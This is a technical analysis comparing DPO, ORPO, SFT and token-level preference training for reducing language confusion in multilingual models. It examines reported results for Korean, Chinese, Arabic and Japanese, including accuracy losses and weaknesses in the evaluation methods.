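When DPO lowers the log-probability of a rejected answer, only a small share of the push can reach the error. Lowering a token's log-probability pushes its score down in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose a rejected answer has 199 correct tokens with an average probability of 0.80 and one stray English token with a probability of 0.05. The correct tokens receive a total push of 199 × 0.20 = 39.8, and the stray token receives 0.95, about 2% of the total.

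DPO also lowers the probability of ordinary Korean words in rejected responses, but much of this effect cancels out over many pairs. Those words also occur in chosen responses, where training raises their probability, while the stray English words occur only in rejected ones. The effect doesn't cancel out if chosen and rejected responses differ in other ways. If a model slips into English mainly when it explains technical subjects, its rejected responses will contain more technical Korean. DPO could then make correct technical explanations less likely, which is one way that training on language alone could lower accuracy.

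Pairs that are identical except for one inserted word solve part of the problem. The text before that word has the same context in both responses, so DPO's upward and downward pushes on it cancel exactly. After the word, the contexts differ, and DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response's continuation even though it is correct Korean. This could teach the model not to return to Korean after a mistake, although no experiment discussed here has tested this.

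Choo and colleagues avoid the problem by training only at the confusion point. Their method, token-level policy optimisation (TLPO), takes these steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, and a detector finds the first token in the wrong language.
2. The software lists the most probable tokens at that position, 16 in the main experiments.
3. It extends each candidate by three tokens to check whether it leads to text in the wrong language.
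4. Training lowers the probability of the candidates that do and raises the others, with a larger push for candidates that were already more probable.

The rest of the answer provides no training signal. Averaged across four models and four languages, accuracy fell by 0.3 points with TLPO and 2.4 points with DPO. This is consistent with penalising whole responses being harmful, but the methods also differ in other ways, including how they generate training data. TLPO works for language confusion because a detector can locate the error. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to apply to faults such as unhelpfulness, which have no single location.

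### Teaching a model which language to choose

Credit assignment is much easier when the whole rejected response is in the wrong language. *OLA* used DPO to teach models which language to use when a prompt mixes Korean and English. The models could already write in both languages, and when told which one to use, they almost always used it.

The researchers started from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 model that had already undergone DPO. They took prompts from LIMA, a small instruction collection, and rewrote them using the grammar of one language and some noun phrases from another. In each pair, only the chosen response was in the language of the grammar. They trained the model for a single pass through the 1,079 pairs in batches of 64, which is at most 17 updates.

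They left out the reference model to save memory. The margin m then becomes β [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)], so the weight σ(−m) depends on which response is more likely under the current model. If the wrong-language response's log-probability is higher by 40, the weight starts at 0.98 with β = 0.1, compared with 0.50 in standard DPO. This version gives the most weight to prompts where the wrong-language response is much more likely, but it has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

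The next table gives the share of responses that were mainly in the expected language.

| Type of prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English grammar, Korean phrases | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean grammar, English phrases | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Korean instruction, English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| English instruction, Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| English grammar, Chinese phrases | 32.5% | 49.1% |
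| Chinese grammar, English phrases | 97.4% | 95.9% |

The training data contained only the kinds of prompt in the first two rows, so the gain of 16.6 points on English prompts with Chinese phrases suggests that the model learned something more general than a rule about Korean. The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than its table for English prompts, with final rates of 62.1% for those with Korean phrases and 48.0% for those with Chinese phrases.

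The improvement was uneven. The model's score on English instructions about Korean text fell by four points, although a fall of that size on 540 prompts built from 54 templates could be chance. After training, the model still chose the wrong language for a third of the English prompts with Korean phrases and about half of those with Chinese phrases. Still, DPO did better than prompting. Giving the original OLMo model an explicit rule for choosing the language lowered its score on English prompts with Korean phrases from 57.4% to 34.1%, and adding four examples raised it only to 38.4%.

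These results are compatible with the rise in third-language text. *OLA* labels each sentence with fastText and takes the majority language, so a Korean answer with a few Russian words passes. Its scores for the tuned model therefore don't show whether stray words became more or less common. They also measure only the choice of language, not whether the model's answers remained as accurate.

### Adding language consistency to the selection of pairs

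*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) used DPO to improve the general quality of answers in languages other than English. Tran et al. found that the rule for selecting preference pairs could reduce language confusion or make it far worse. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B already trained with SFT and DPO, and used it to generate ten responses to each prompt in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French.

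The simpler rule, multilingual self-alignment (MSA), rewards responses that are close in meaning to the model's own English answers. It compares the model's internal states at layer 15, about halfway through the network, where they depend little on the language of the text. The reward, r_MSA, is the average cosine similarity between a response's states and those of the English answers. The weakness is that an English response to a French prompt can score very well.

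LaCoMSA adds a language check at the last layer, where states differ more by language. The researchers average the states of text in each language to get a typical state, or centroid. The language score φ is a response's similarity to the centroid of the target language minus its similarity to the English centroid. The final reward, at the settings they used, is

r = r_MSA × σ(0.5 (φ − r_MSA))

Suppose a French response has r_MSA = 0.90 and φ = 0.2, while an English response to the same prompt has r_MSA = 0.95 and φ = −0.2. MSA alone ranks the English response higher. With the language check, the rewards are 0.37 for the French response and 0.34 for the English one, so the order reverses.

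The researchers then trained with DPO plus the added likelihood term, using β = 0.1. They repeated the process once with new responses from the trained model. The table shows the share of answers in the prompt's language on X-AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions.

| Model | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.2% | 70.9% | 73.0% | 84.2% |
| MSA, first round | 34.4% | 30.3% | 37.5% | 50.4% |
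| MSA, second round | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| LaCoMSA, first round | 84.4% | 78.6% | 82.7% | 90.2% |
| LaCoMSA, second round | 89.6% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 93.5% |

Without the language check, two rounds of training made the model answer almost entirely in English. The loss and training settings were the same, so the selection of pairs caused the difference. The added likelihood term did not prevent this, because it makes the chosen response more likely whatever its language. Any preference training on multilingual prompts therefore needs a language check on the chosen responses, even when its goal is unrelated to language.

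Answer quality also improved. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.3% to 19.1% on average across the five languages, while MSA ended at 6.4%. However, a judge does not always penalise answers in the wrong language. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, the first round of MSA raised the average score from 6.2 to 7.2, but the share of answers in the right language fell from 76% to 49%.

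Scores on the knowledge tests changed little. After two rounds of LaCoMSA, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.1% on multilingual MMLU and fell from 46.5% to 45.6% on the ARC science questions. But the MSA model, which by then answered nearly every open-ended prompt in English, scored 55.2% and 46.2% on the same tests. These tests evidently do not measure which language a model writes in, so they cannot confirm that its answers in Spanish or Russian are as accurate as before.

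## ORPO and the Korean comparison with SFT and DPO

ORPO trains on the chosen response as SFT does and adds a penalty that compares it with the rejected one. It resembles DPO with the added SFT term, but it uses no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) proposed the method in *ORPO* after observing a side effect of SFT. When they trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the chosen responses from a set of English conversations, the rejected responses also became more likely, sometimes more so than the chosen ones.

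Two English replies to the same message share much of their vocabulary and style, so training on one also makes the other more likely. A Korean answer shares almost no words with its English version, so SFT on the Korean answer should raise the probability of the English one much less. This weakens the case for a separate penalty on the rejected response when that response is entirely in another language.

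### The odds-ratio loss

ORPO uses the length-normalised probability P of a response. For a response y with m tokens,

log P(y) = (1/m) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it doesn't shrink just because a response is long. The odds of the response are P / (1 − P). A P of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a P of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The odds ratio OR is the odds of the chosen response y_w divided by the odds of the rejected response y_l, and the loss is

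L = −log P(y_w) − λ log σ(log OR)

The first term is the SFT loss, here averaged over the tokens. The second is the penalty, weighted by λ. Since σ(log OR) equals OR / (1 + OR), the unweighted penalty is log(1 + 1/OR).

Suppose P is 0.5 for a Korean answer and 0.4 for the rejected English one. Their odds are 1 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.51. The SFT loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds only 0.05, so most of the objective here comes from the SFT loss.

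The gradient leads to the same conclusion. Each training step raises log P(y_w) with a weight of 1 + λδ / (1 − P(y_w)) and lowers log P(y_l) with a weight of λδ / (1 − P(y_l)), where δ = 1 / (1 + OR). In the example, δ is 0.4. The table shows these weights for three values of λ, and the results when Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with the same values on a general set of English preference pairs.

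| λ | Penalty added to the loss | Upward weight, chosen | Downward weight, rejected | Log-probabilities in Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.08 | 0.07 | Chosen rose, rejected did not fall |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.40 | 0.33 | Chosen rose, rejected fell |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 1.80 | 0.67 | Both fell, and the margin grew |

At λ = 1.0, the chosen responses became less likely, so likelihood displacement can occur in ORPO despite its SFT term. That model also did worse than the λ = 0.1 version on the extraction, mathematics and reasoning questions of MT-Bench, but better on humanities and role-play. A stronger penalty may therefore reduce accuracy on questions with definite answers.

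The factor 1 / (1 − P) strengthens the push when a response is likely, rising from 1.1 when P is 0.1 to 10 when P is 0.9. This is useful for the rejected response, because the push is stronger while that response is still likely. Hong and colleagues mistakenly write that the factor strengthens the push when a response is unlikely.

ORPO uses odds instead of plain probabilities to keep the penalty mild. In the example, the ratio of the probabilities is 1.25 and the ratio of the odds is 1.5. Because the odds ratio is further from 1, the penalty shrinks before training has lowered the rejected response's probability very far. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the rejected responses quickly fell below −4, a typical token probability of under 2%. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

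The weight is called `beta` in Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* documentation, with a default of 0.1. Lee and colleagues also call it β and report a value of 0.1 for both ORPO and DPO. Equal values don't make the two methods comparable, because a larger β strengthens the penalty in ORPO, while in DPO it makes the push on a pair fade after a smaller change. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) point out this double use of the name in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They add a separate β to ORPO that multiplies the log odds ratio, as β multiplies the log-probabilities in DPO.

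### Training without a reference model

For each pair, DPO runs both the model in training and its frozen copy on both responses, which takes four forward passes. ORPO has no frozen copy, so it takes two. Both methods also need two backward passes to compute the gradients, and each takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The total compute per pair is therefore equal to about eight forward passes for DPO and six for ORPO. ORPO also saves the memory for the frozen copy, about 14 GB for a model with seven billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. Developers who use DPO on a fixed set of pairs can get most of these savings by computing the frozen copy's probabilities once, before training starts.

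Dropping the reference model also changes which pairs have the most influence. DPO weights a pair by how much the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has changed since training began, while ORPO weights it by which response is more likely now. In the earlier example of a Korean answer and its English version, DPO's weight σ(−m) was only 0.05 once the gap had narrowed from 40 to 10, so the pair had little further effect on training. Suppose both answers have 100 tokens and their log-probabilities are now −105 for the Korean answer and −95 for the English one. P is then 0.35 and 0.39, and ORPO's weight δ is 0.54 because the English answer is still more likely.

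Length normalisation also means that making the first token unlikely is not enough to remove the penalty. Suppose each token of a 100-token English answer has a probability of 0.5, and training lowers the first one to 0.001. The whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, but P falls only from 0.50 to 0.47. ORPO will therefore continue to make English words less likely throughout the answer, even after an English start. This follows from the formula, but no experiment discussed here has tested it directly.

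ORPO's disadvantage is that nothing in its loss keeps the model near its starting point, since the odds-ratio loss, as Gorbatovski and colleagues note, has no explicit constraint towards a reference model. At low values of λ, most of the loss is SFT, so ORPO should carry much the same risk of catastrophic forgetting as SFT when the chosen answers come from another source.

### The Korean results

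Lee and colleagues presented their comparison at a student research workshop in July 2025. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM2 1.7B and OLMo2 7B, two small open models they selected because both could write Korean. They trained on about 10,000 Korean prompts with Korean chosen answers and English rejected ones. SFT used only the Korean answers. Each model then answered the same 1,000 prompts three times at each of three temperatures.

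Their LPR is the share of sentences in which at least 90% of the tokens are Korean. The table shows the percentage of responses with an LPR above 0.9.

| Model and temperature | Before training | DPO | SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, T = 0.7 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| SmolLM2, T = 1.0 | 88.5 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolLM2, T = 1.2 | 71.2 | 90.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo2, T = 0.7 | 71.2 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
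| OLMo2, T = 1.0 | 46.0 | 89.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| OLMo2, T = 1.2 | 0.5 | 52.1 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

The largest differences are in the last row, at a temperature of 1.2. Almost none of the original OLMo2's responses passed, and just over half did after DPO. After either SFT or ORPO, 96.8% passed.

This measure is stricter than it looks, because in a response of ten sentences or fewer, a single failed sentence lowers the LPR to 0.9 or less and the whole response fails. At the highest temperature, OLMo2's text after DPO was 96.5% Korean, yet nearly half of its responses failed. Some failures are harmless. Lee and colleagues reproduce a three-sentence Korean answer about types of invention that scores 0.67. It contains the English word "paradigm", but also "R&D" and Chinese characters in brackets after Korean terms, both of which are normal in Korean writing.

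Lee and colleagues also report the share of all tokens that are Korean. The scores after SFT and ORPO are so close to 100% that the differences are easier to see as non-Korean tokens per 10,000.

| Model and temperature | Before training | DPO | SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, T = 0.7 | 179 | 240 | 2 | 1 |
| SmolLM2, T = 1.0 | 304 | 143 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolLM2, T = 1.2 | 1,047 | 177 | 2 | 1 |
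| OLMo2, T = 0.7 | 182 | 41 | 4 | 2 |
| OLMo2, T = 1.0 | 424 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| OLMo2, T = 1.2 | 3,201 | 351 | 30 | 38 |

At the lowest temperature, both models wrote about 98% of their tokens in Korean before training, so most of their errors must have been isolated words or short passages in mainly Korean answers, unlike the all-English rejected responses in the training pairs. SFT still removed nearly all of these errors. It worked much better here than for Command R, perhaps because every SFT answer in the Korean experiment was entirely in Korean, while most of Command R's SFT data was in English.

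Lee and colleagues describe ORPO as matching or slightly exceeding SFT, but their results support only the claim that it matches. They report four language scores for each of the six combinations of model and temperature. ORPO scores higher in nine of the 24 comparisons, SFT scores higher in four, and they are equal in 11. The largest difference, 0.34 points in OLMo2's average LPR at the highest temperature, favours SFT.

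SFT and ORPO could still differ slightly, because both score so close to the maximum that a small difference would be hard to detect. At T = 0.7, OLMo2 wrote four non-Korean tokens per 10,000 after SFT and two after ORPO. If errors were independent and answers had 200 tokens, about 8% of answers would contain at least one such token after SFT and 4% after ORPO. Users might notice that difference, but the counts are too small and too heavily rounded to establish that it is real, and SFT had fewer errors at T = 1.2. Both methods scored 96.8%, but the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 0.9 points if all 3,000 responses are independent, and about 1.5 points if the three responses to each prompt always pass or fail together.

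### Why DPO did worse

Lee and colleagues say they did not analyse why ORPO outperformed DPO. One possible reason is that SFT and ORPO directly raise the probability of the right token, which helps it stay likely at high temperatures. Suppose the right Korean token has a probability of 90% at T = 1, and 1,000 other tokens share the rest equally. At T = 1.2, its probability falls to 66%. If it starts at 99%, it falls only to 94%. DPO trains only the difference between two responses, so it may leave the probabilities more spread out.

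Hong and colleagues found some evidence of this in English. They sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar each prompt's answers were to one another. For Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.89 after ORPO and 0.80 after SFT followed by DPO. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. They infer that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens, while DPO leaves a smoother distribution.

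This cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also did worse at T = 0.7. At that temperature, it cut OLMo2's non-Korean tokens by more than three quarters, but SmolLM2 produced more of them after DPO than before. The all-English rejected responses may be part of the reason, since they may teach a model only which language to start in.

DPO may also have been run without SFT, which ORPO includes. Developers usually run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, but Lee and colleagues describe no such stage. The comparison between ORPO and DPO could therefore largely measure the effect of SFT.

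Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how this stage affects general answer quality in English. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and had GPT models judge the answers. The table gives the win rates on two sets of open-ended instructions, with the win rates on the first set adjusted for answer length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| ORPO on the base model | 14.8% | 8.4% |
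| SFT, then ORPO with both terms | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO's penalty alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

After a separate SFT stage, ORPO's odds-ratio penalty and DPO performed about equally well. Standard ORPO, without that stage, did much worse, even with the best λ tested (1.0, from a range of 0.1 to 1.0). Running SFT first therefore mattered much more than the choice between the odds ratio and DPO's comparison with a reference model, where the odds ratio had no clear advantage. These results measure answer quality, so they don't show how well either method prevents language confusion. But they make it unlikely that the odds ratio alone explains a difference as large as 52.1% against 96.8%.

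A fairer Korean comparison would run DPO after SFT on the same chosen answers. In another experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, most methods needed only 5 to 10% of an SFT collection, roughly 10,000 to 21,000 examples, to reach at least 95% of their full-data score. The Korean dataset might therefore be large enough.

Lee and colleagues describe the conditions for their comparison as identical, but the reported settings differ.

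| Setting | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | RMSprop |
| Examples per update | 128 | 64 |
| Number of updates | 223 | 467 |
| Pairs processed in total | About 28,500 | About 29,900 |

ORPO and DPO both processed each pair about three times, but DPO made twice as many updates, each based on half as many pairs. Lee and colleagues report no corresponding settings for SFT and no learning rate for any method. The missing learning rates matter because a rate that suits one method could make another look ineffective. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results for standard ORPO on the base model at a rate of 0.00001, but for ORPO's penalty after SFT the best rate was 0.0000005, 20 times lower.

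DPO may also have been poorly tuned in the original ORPO experiments. Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with SFT and then DPO, but could not evaluate its output. Their DPO learning rate was five times the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so the failure is weak evidence of how DPO performs with suitable settings.

### A larger gap between clean and mixed text

ORPO's advantage over SFT was clearest when Lee and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to answers they supplied. They used questions from HC3, which they had not trained on, and compared each model's loss on a clean Korean answer with its loss on a rejected one. A larger gap means the model gives the rejected answer a lower probability relative to the clean one.

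Pretraining alone had not produced a growing gap between the losses on clean and mixed text. In OLMo2, the gap was no wider in the 7B model than in the 1B model. After ORPO, the gap on HC3 was 0.84 for SmolLM2 and 4.68 for OLMo2, the largest of any training method for both models. If these are average losses per token in natural logarithms, a typical token in the rejected answers was 2.3 times less likely than one in the clean answers for SmolLM2, and 108 times less likely for OLMo2.

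Lee and colleagues conclude that ORPO strengthens the model's internal preference for answers in one language. Their paper describes HC3's rejected answers as entirely English in one place and as code-mixed in another. This matters because if the answers are entirely English, the test repeats ORPO's training task with new questions, and a large gap mainly shows that the model learned the task it was trained on. The paper gives numerical gaps only for ORPO and shows the others in charts, so it is hard to tell exactly how much the penalty added.

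The larger gap did not improve the output. At T = 1.2, OLMo2 wrote slightly more non-Korean tokens after ORPO than after SFT. The gap measures the probability of a rejected answer that someone else has already written. When the model writes its own answer, most of that text matters only if the model first slips into the wrong language, which it rarely did after SFT.

The penalty might still help after a slip into English, because ORPO lowers the probability of further English text. Researchers could test this by inserting an English word into an unfinished Korean answer and letting each model continue, which Lee and colleagues did not do. The penalty might also have had more effect if they had trained on their pairs with inserted foreign words.

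The same penalty could cause problems when English is the right language, since every English answer in the training data was a rejected one. Lee and colleagues tested only Korean output, so they could not tell whether the models had learned to avoid English altogether.

### Korean knowledge and reasoning

Lee and colleagues checked whether training had damaged the models' knowledge using HAE-RAE, a Korean multiple-choice test of general knowledge, history, loanwords and rare vocabulary. They found no significant loss of accuracy after SFT or ORPO. However, they show the average scores only in a chart without margins of error, and when discussing the test they mention the original, SFT and ORPO models but not the DPO model, so these results can't be used to rank the three methods by accuracy.

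The result is reassuring about Korean knowledge, but Lee and colleagues ran no reasoning tests. A multiple-choice test requires little writing, so it can miss changes in how a model explains or works through a problem. Small models with limited knowledge of Korean may also have little accuracy to lose on such questions.

They also did not assess the content or measure the average length of the answers to the 1,000 prompts. A fluent Korean answer with the wrong facts would get a perfect language score, and so would a single Korean sentence in reply to a question that needs a page. The near-perfect language scores therefore cannot show that the answers were as useful as before.

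Lee and colleagues also did not vary the weight of the penalty, keeping it at 0.1. They cite the original ORPO paper for this value, but in that paper Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for Phi-2. A higher weight might have separated ORPO from SFT more clearly in the models' output, but in Mistral the highest weight came with weaker mathematics and reasoning. The Korean experiment could not have detected such a loss. Choo and colleagues criticise it for testing only question answering. In their own tests on four stronger models, ORPO lowered average accuracy by about three points.

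## The comparison across four models and four languages

The Korean experiment covered one language and did not test reasoning. Choo and colleagues at Samsung SDS presented a much broader comparison at the ACL conference in July 2026. They trained each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B) separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, which makes 16 runs per method.

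The response pass rate (RPR), the share of responses with no confused word, is an average over five tests. Mean accuracy covers ten scores: seven from tests in English, two from tests in the target language, and one from English maths problems that the model had to solve in the target language. In every test, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

### The averages

The first results use English-neutral scoring, which ignores English words. The last row shows token-level policy optimisation (TLPO), the paper's own method, which trains only at the point where language confusion occurs.

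| Method | RPR | Mean accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.68% | 58.35% | |
| SFT | 99.14% | 50.71% | −7.64 |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | −2.41 |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | −3.23 |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% | −0.27 |

Before training, 3.3% of responses contained a confused word. SFT removed about three quarters of these failures, DPO half and ORPO less than a fifth. All the training prompts were monolingual, but the benefit carried over to cross-lingual prompts, where SFT cut the failure rate from 6.3% to 2.6%.

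The results differ by language. Each cell below gives the RPR followed by mean accuracy, averaged over the four models.

| Target language | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 98.6 / 59.3 | 99.6 / 49.1 | 98.8 / 59.0 | 98.7 / 57.9 |
| Arabic | 94.7 / 58.1 | 98.8 / 53.1 | 97.4 / 57.8 | 95.6 / 57.2 |
| Korean | 95.3 / 57.8 | 99.1 / 52.2 | 98.5 / 57.3 | 95.8 / 55.8 |
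| Japanese | 98.1 / 58.1 | 99.1 / 48.4 | 98.6 / 49.6 | 99.0 / 49.6 |

Most of the gains were in Arabic and Korean, where confusion was already more common. In some runs, there was almost no confusion to correct. Llama's RPR was already 99.7% in Chinese and 99.6% in Japanese, and SFT lowered both figures slightly and reduced accuracy by 3.6 points in Chinese and 2.3 in Japanese. Developers can avoid such a loss by measuring confusion in each language before they train.

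ORPO increased Qwen3's language confusion in Arabic, where its RPR fell from 95.0% to 92.1%, and in Korean, where it fell from 95.6% to 92.3%. DPO improved three of the models but raised Gemma's RPR only from 95.6% to 96.2%.

DPO also left some unusually severe failures. On the Arabic knowledge questions, the share of Ministral's responses containing a confused word rose from 2.4% before training to 2.9% after DPO, while the share of all words that were confused rose from 0.4% to 5.4%. Even if every word in the failed responses was confused, those responses must have been nearly twice as long as the average one, so the model probably wrote at length in the wrong script. Likelihood displacement could cause this by moving probability to text in a third language, but Choo and colleagues did not track where DPO moved probability.

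### One failed run

DPO and ORPO lowered accuracy by more than eight points in Japanese, compared with two points or less in the other languages. Nearly all of that drop comes from Qwen3, whose mean accuracy in the Japanese run fell from 67.81% to 34.44% with DPO and to 37.24% with ORPO.

| Qwen3 8B, trained for Japanese | Before | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
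| ARC-Challenge (school science, multiple choice) | 90.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, multiple choice) | 45.8 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 32.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) in English | 78.3 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 25.6 |
| GSM8K with solutions in Japanese | 90.0 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 59.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.7 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Instruction-following in Japanese | 62.1 | 39.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

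After DPO, the model followed almost none of the Japanese instructions correctly. The language scores did not reflect this failure, since 99.2% of responses were free of language confusion.

Choo and colleagues do not discuss this run. The unchanged ARC-Challenge score suggests that the model kept its basic knowledge. It may have stopped writing out its reasoning. It could then still answer easy questions, but its GPQA score would fall towards the 25% expected from guessing, and most maths problems would be too hard. Preference pairs sampled from the model could teach it to write less, since clean responses tend to be shorter than confused ones. But the researchers report no response lengths for DPO or ORPO, so this is only a possible cause.

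The next table leaves this run out for every method and averages the other 15.

| Method | RPR | Mean accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.58% | 57.72% | |
| SFT | 99.11% | 50.94% | −6.8 |
| DPO | 98.25% | 57.37% | −0.4 |
| ORPO | 97.15% | 56.31% | −1.4 |
| TLPO | 99.14% | 57.41% | −0.3 |

One run therefore accounts for most of the accuracy that DPO and ORPO appeared to lose. In the other 15 runs, the change after DPO ranged from −1.1 to +0.3 points. By the formula given earlier, the average of a run's ten scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so most of these changes are too small to interpret individually. Fourteen of the 15 changes were negative, which suggests a small real loss, although the runs share the same English questions and so are not independent evidence. ORPO lowered accuracy in all 15 runs and scored below DPO in 13.

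The full set of averages reflects the risk that training fails, which happened once in 16 runs with each preference method. The reduced set better shows the usual effect on accuracy, because a developer who tested accuracy would notice a loss of 30 points and discard the model.

### How much accuracy SFT really cost

SFT lowered mean accuracy in all 16 runs. Ten runs lost between 1.8 and 4.6 points, and the other six (all four Gemma runs and the Chinese and Japanese runs of Qwen3) lost between 11 and 21. Scores rose on some individual tests and fell on others. The next table gives scores before and after SFT, averaged over the four languages.

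| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Ministral 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K in English | 78.9 → 76.7 | 78.3 → 57.4 | 79.4 → 78.7 | 77.3 → 24.7 |
| MATH | 49.5 → 43.7 | 74.7 → 41.8 | 52.4 → 41.1 | 21.2 → 38.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (general reasoning) | 51.5 → 57.7 | 40.4 → 56.3 | 52.6 → 55.1 | 55.9 → 57.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.7 → 83.9 | 90.4 → 91.4 | 81.0 → 81.7 | 75.1 → 74.3 |
| Translated MMLU (knowledge) | 50.5 → 37.5 | 67.9 → 56.9 | 47.6 → 41.3 | 54.4 → 50.5 |
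| Instruction-following in English | 74.7 → 72.5 | 82.2 → 67.1 | 53.6 → 51.6 | 68.2 → 53.4 |

Gemma's results are hard to explain as a loss of mathematical ability. After SFT, its score on school problems fell by two thirds to 25%, while its score on much harder competition problems nearly doubled to 39%.

A change in answer format is a more likely explanation. The GSM8K prompt requires the response to end with "The final answer is" and the answer. SFT on general answers that lack this ending could teach a model to leave it out, and a scoring script that searches for it would then miss correct answers. Choo and colleagues do not report how their script treats a correct answer in another format.

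The scores before training also suggest that the script missed correct answers. Qwen3 scored 78.3% on GSM8K with English instructions, but between 90.0% and 92.7% on the same English problems with instructions in one of the target languages. The model is unlikely to be worse at mathematics when the whole prompt is in English. Despite leading on most other tests, Qwen3 also scored lowest of the four models before training on BIG-Bench Hard, where it gained 16 points after SFT.

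Qwen3's MATH score also fell abruptly, from 75% to 10% or 11%, after SFT in Chinese or Japanese, but stayed at about 73% after SFT in Arabic or Korean. A switch to another way of answering could explain such a sharp split between the runs, which a gradual loss of knowledge would be unlikely to produce.

Format probably doesn't explain the whole loss. Without the three maths scores, SFT still lowered mean accuracy by 4.4 points. Scores on the instruction-following tests, which have no final answer to extract, fell by 8.5 points in English and 10.6 in the target language. Llama lost 13 points on the translated MMLU, although that test does require the script to find the chosen option. The Llama and Ministral runs may best show how much SFT ordinarily lowers accuracy here, because their English GSM8K scores barely changed, which suggests that they kept the required answer format. Their mean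 accuracy fell by 2.5 and 3.5 points, but their GSM8K scores fell by 8.4 and 9.0 points when the solutions had to be in the target language.

Rescoring the saved responses with a more tolerant script would settle much of this. Peter and colleagues doubled Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali by using a better script and correcting the questions. Losing the answer format is still a fault if other software has to read the model's answers, but developers could repair it more easily than lost knowledge.

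### Different answers for different methods

SFT's larger loss could also come from its training data, because it used the Bactrian-X answers while DPO and ORPO used the model's own responses. SFT also had more prompts to train on, since it could use every filtered prompt, while DPO and ORPO could use only those that produced both a clean and a confused response. By the earlier rough estimate, Llama would have about 2,800 such prompts in Chinese, so DPO would have had far fewer chances to improve or harm it. Choo and colleagues give a learning rate for TLPO but no separate rates for the other three methods.

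The comparison lacks a control that runs SFT on the model's own clean samples. This run would train on the chosen response from each preference pair, with the same prompts as DPO and a similar number of updates. If it lost little accuracy, the Bactrian-X answers would be the cause of the original drop. If it still lost about seven points, the cause would be SFT itself.

If the researchers kept their software library's default weight of 0.1, ORPO is close to this control, because most of its training signal came from SFT on the chosen response. ORPO lost 1.4 points outside the failed run, compared with 6.8 for SFT on Bactrian-X, which suggests that the source of the answers, the amount of training or both caused most of SFT's loss. ORPO also removed little confusion, which suggests that SFT on a model's own clean samples would reduce confusion less than SFT on Bactrian-X did.

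Other researchers have run versions of the control for other tasks. Chen and colleagues trained four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on correct answers from either the model being trained or the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Training on the larger model's answers improved instruction-following more but also caused more forgetting on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues separated two features that distinguish reinforcement learning from SFT, training on the model's own responses and pushing the model away from incorrect ones. One of their methods was a form of SFT that kept sampling new responses from the model during training and trained it only on the correct ones. The resulting model stayed closer to the starting model than one trained with ordinary SFT and kept more of its earlier abilities. SFT on responses from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning also produced about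 the same gains and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. These results imply that DPO's smaller losses need not come from its use of rejected responses.

Training on a model's own answers may also protect its answer format. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sampled several solutions to each GSM8K training problem from a 4B Qwen3 model and used the first correct one for SFT, to keep the model's usual reasoning and formatting. The model's GSM8K accuracy rose to 94.6%, but it was trained on GSM8K problems, so the result does not show what would happen after training on unrelated prompts.

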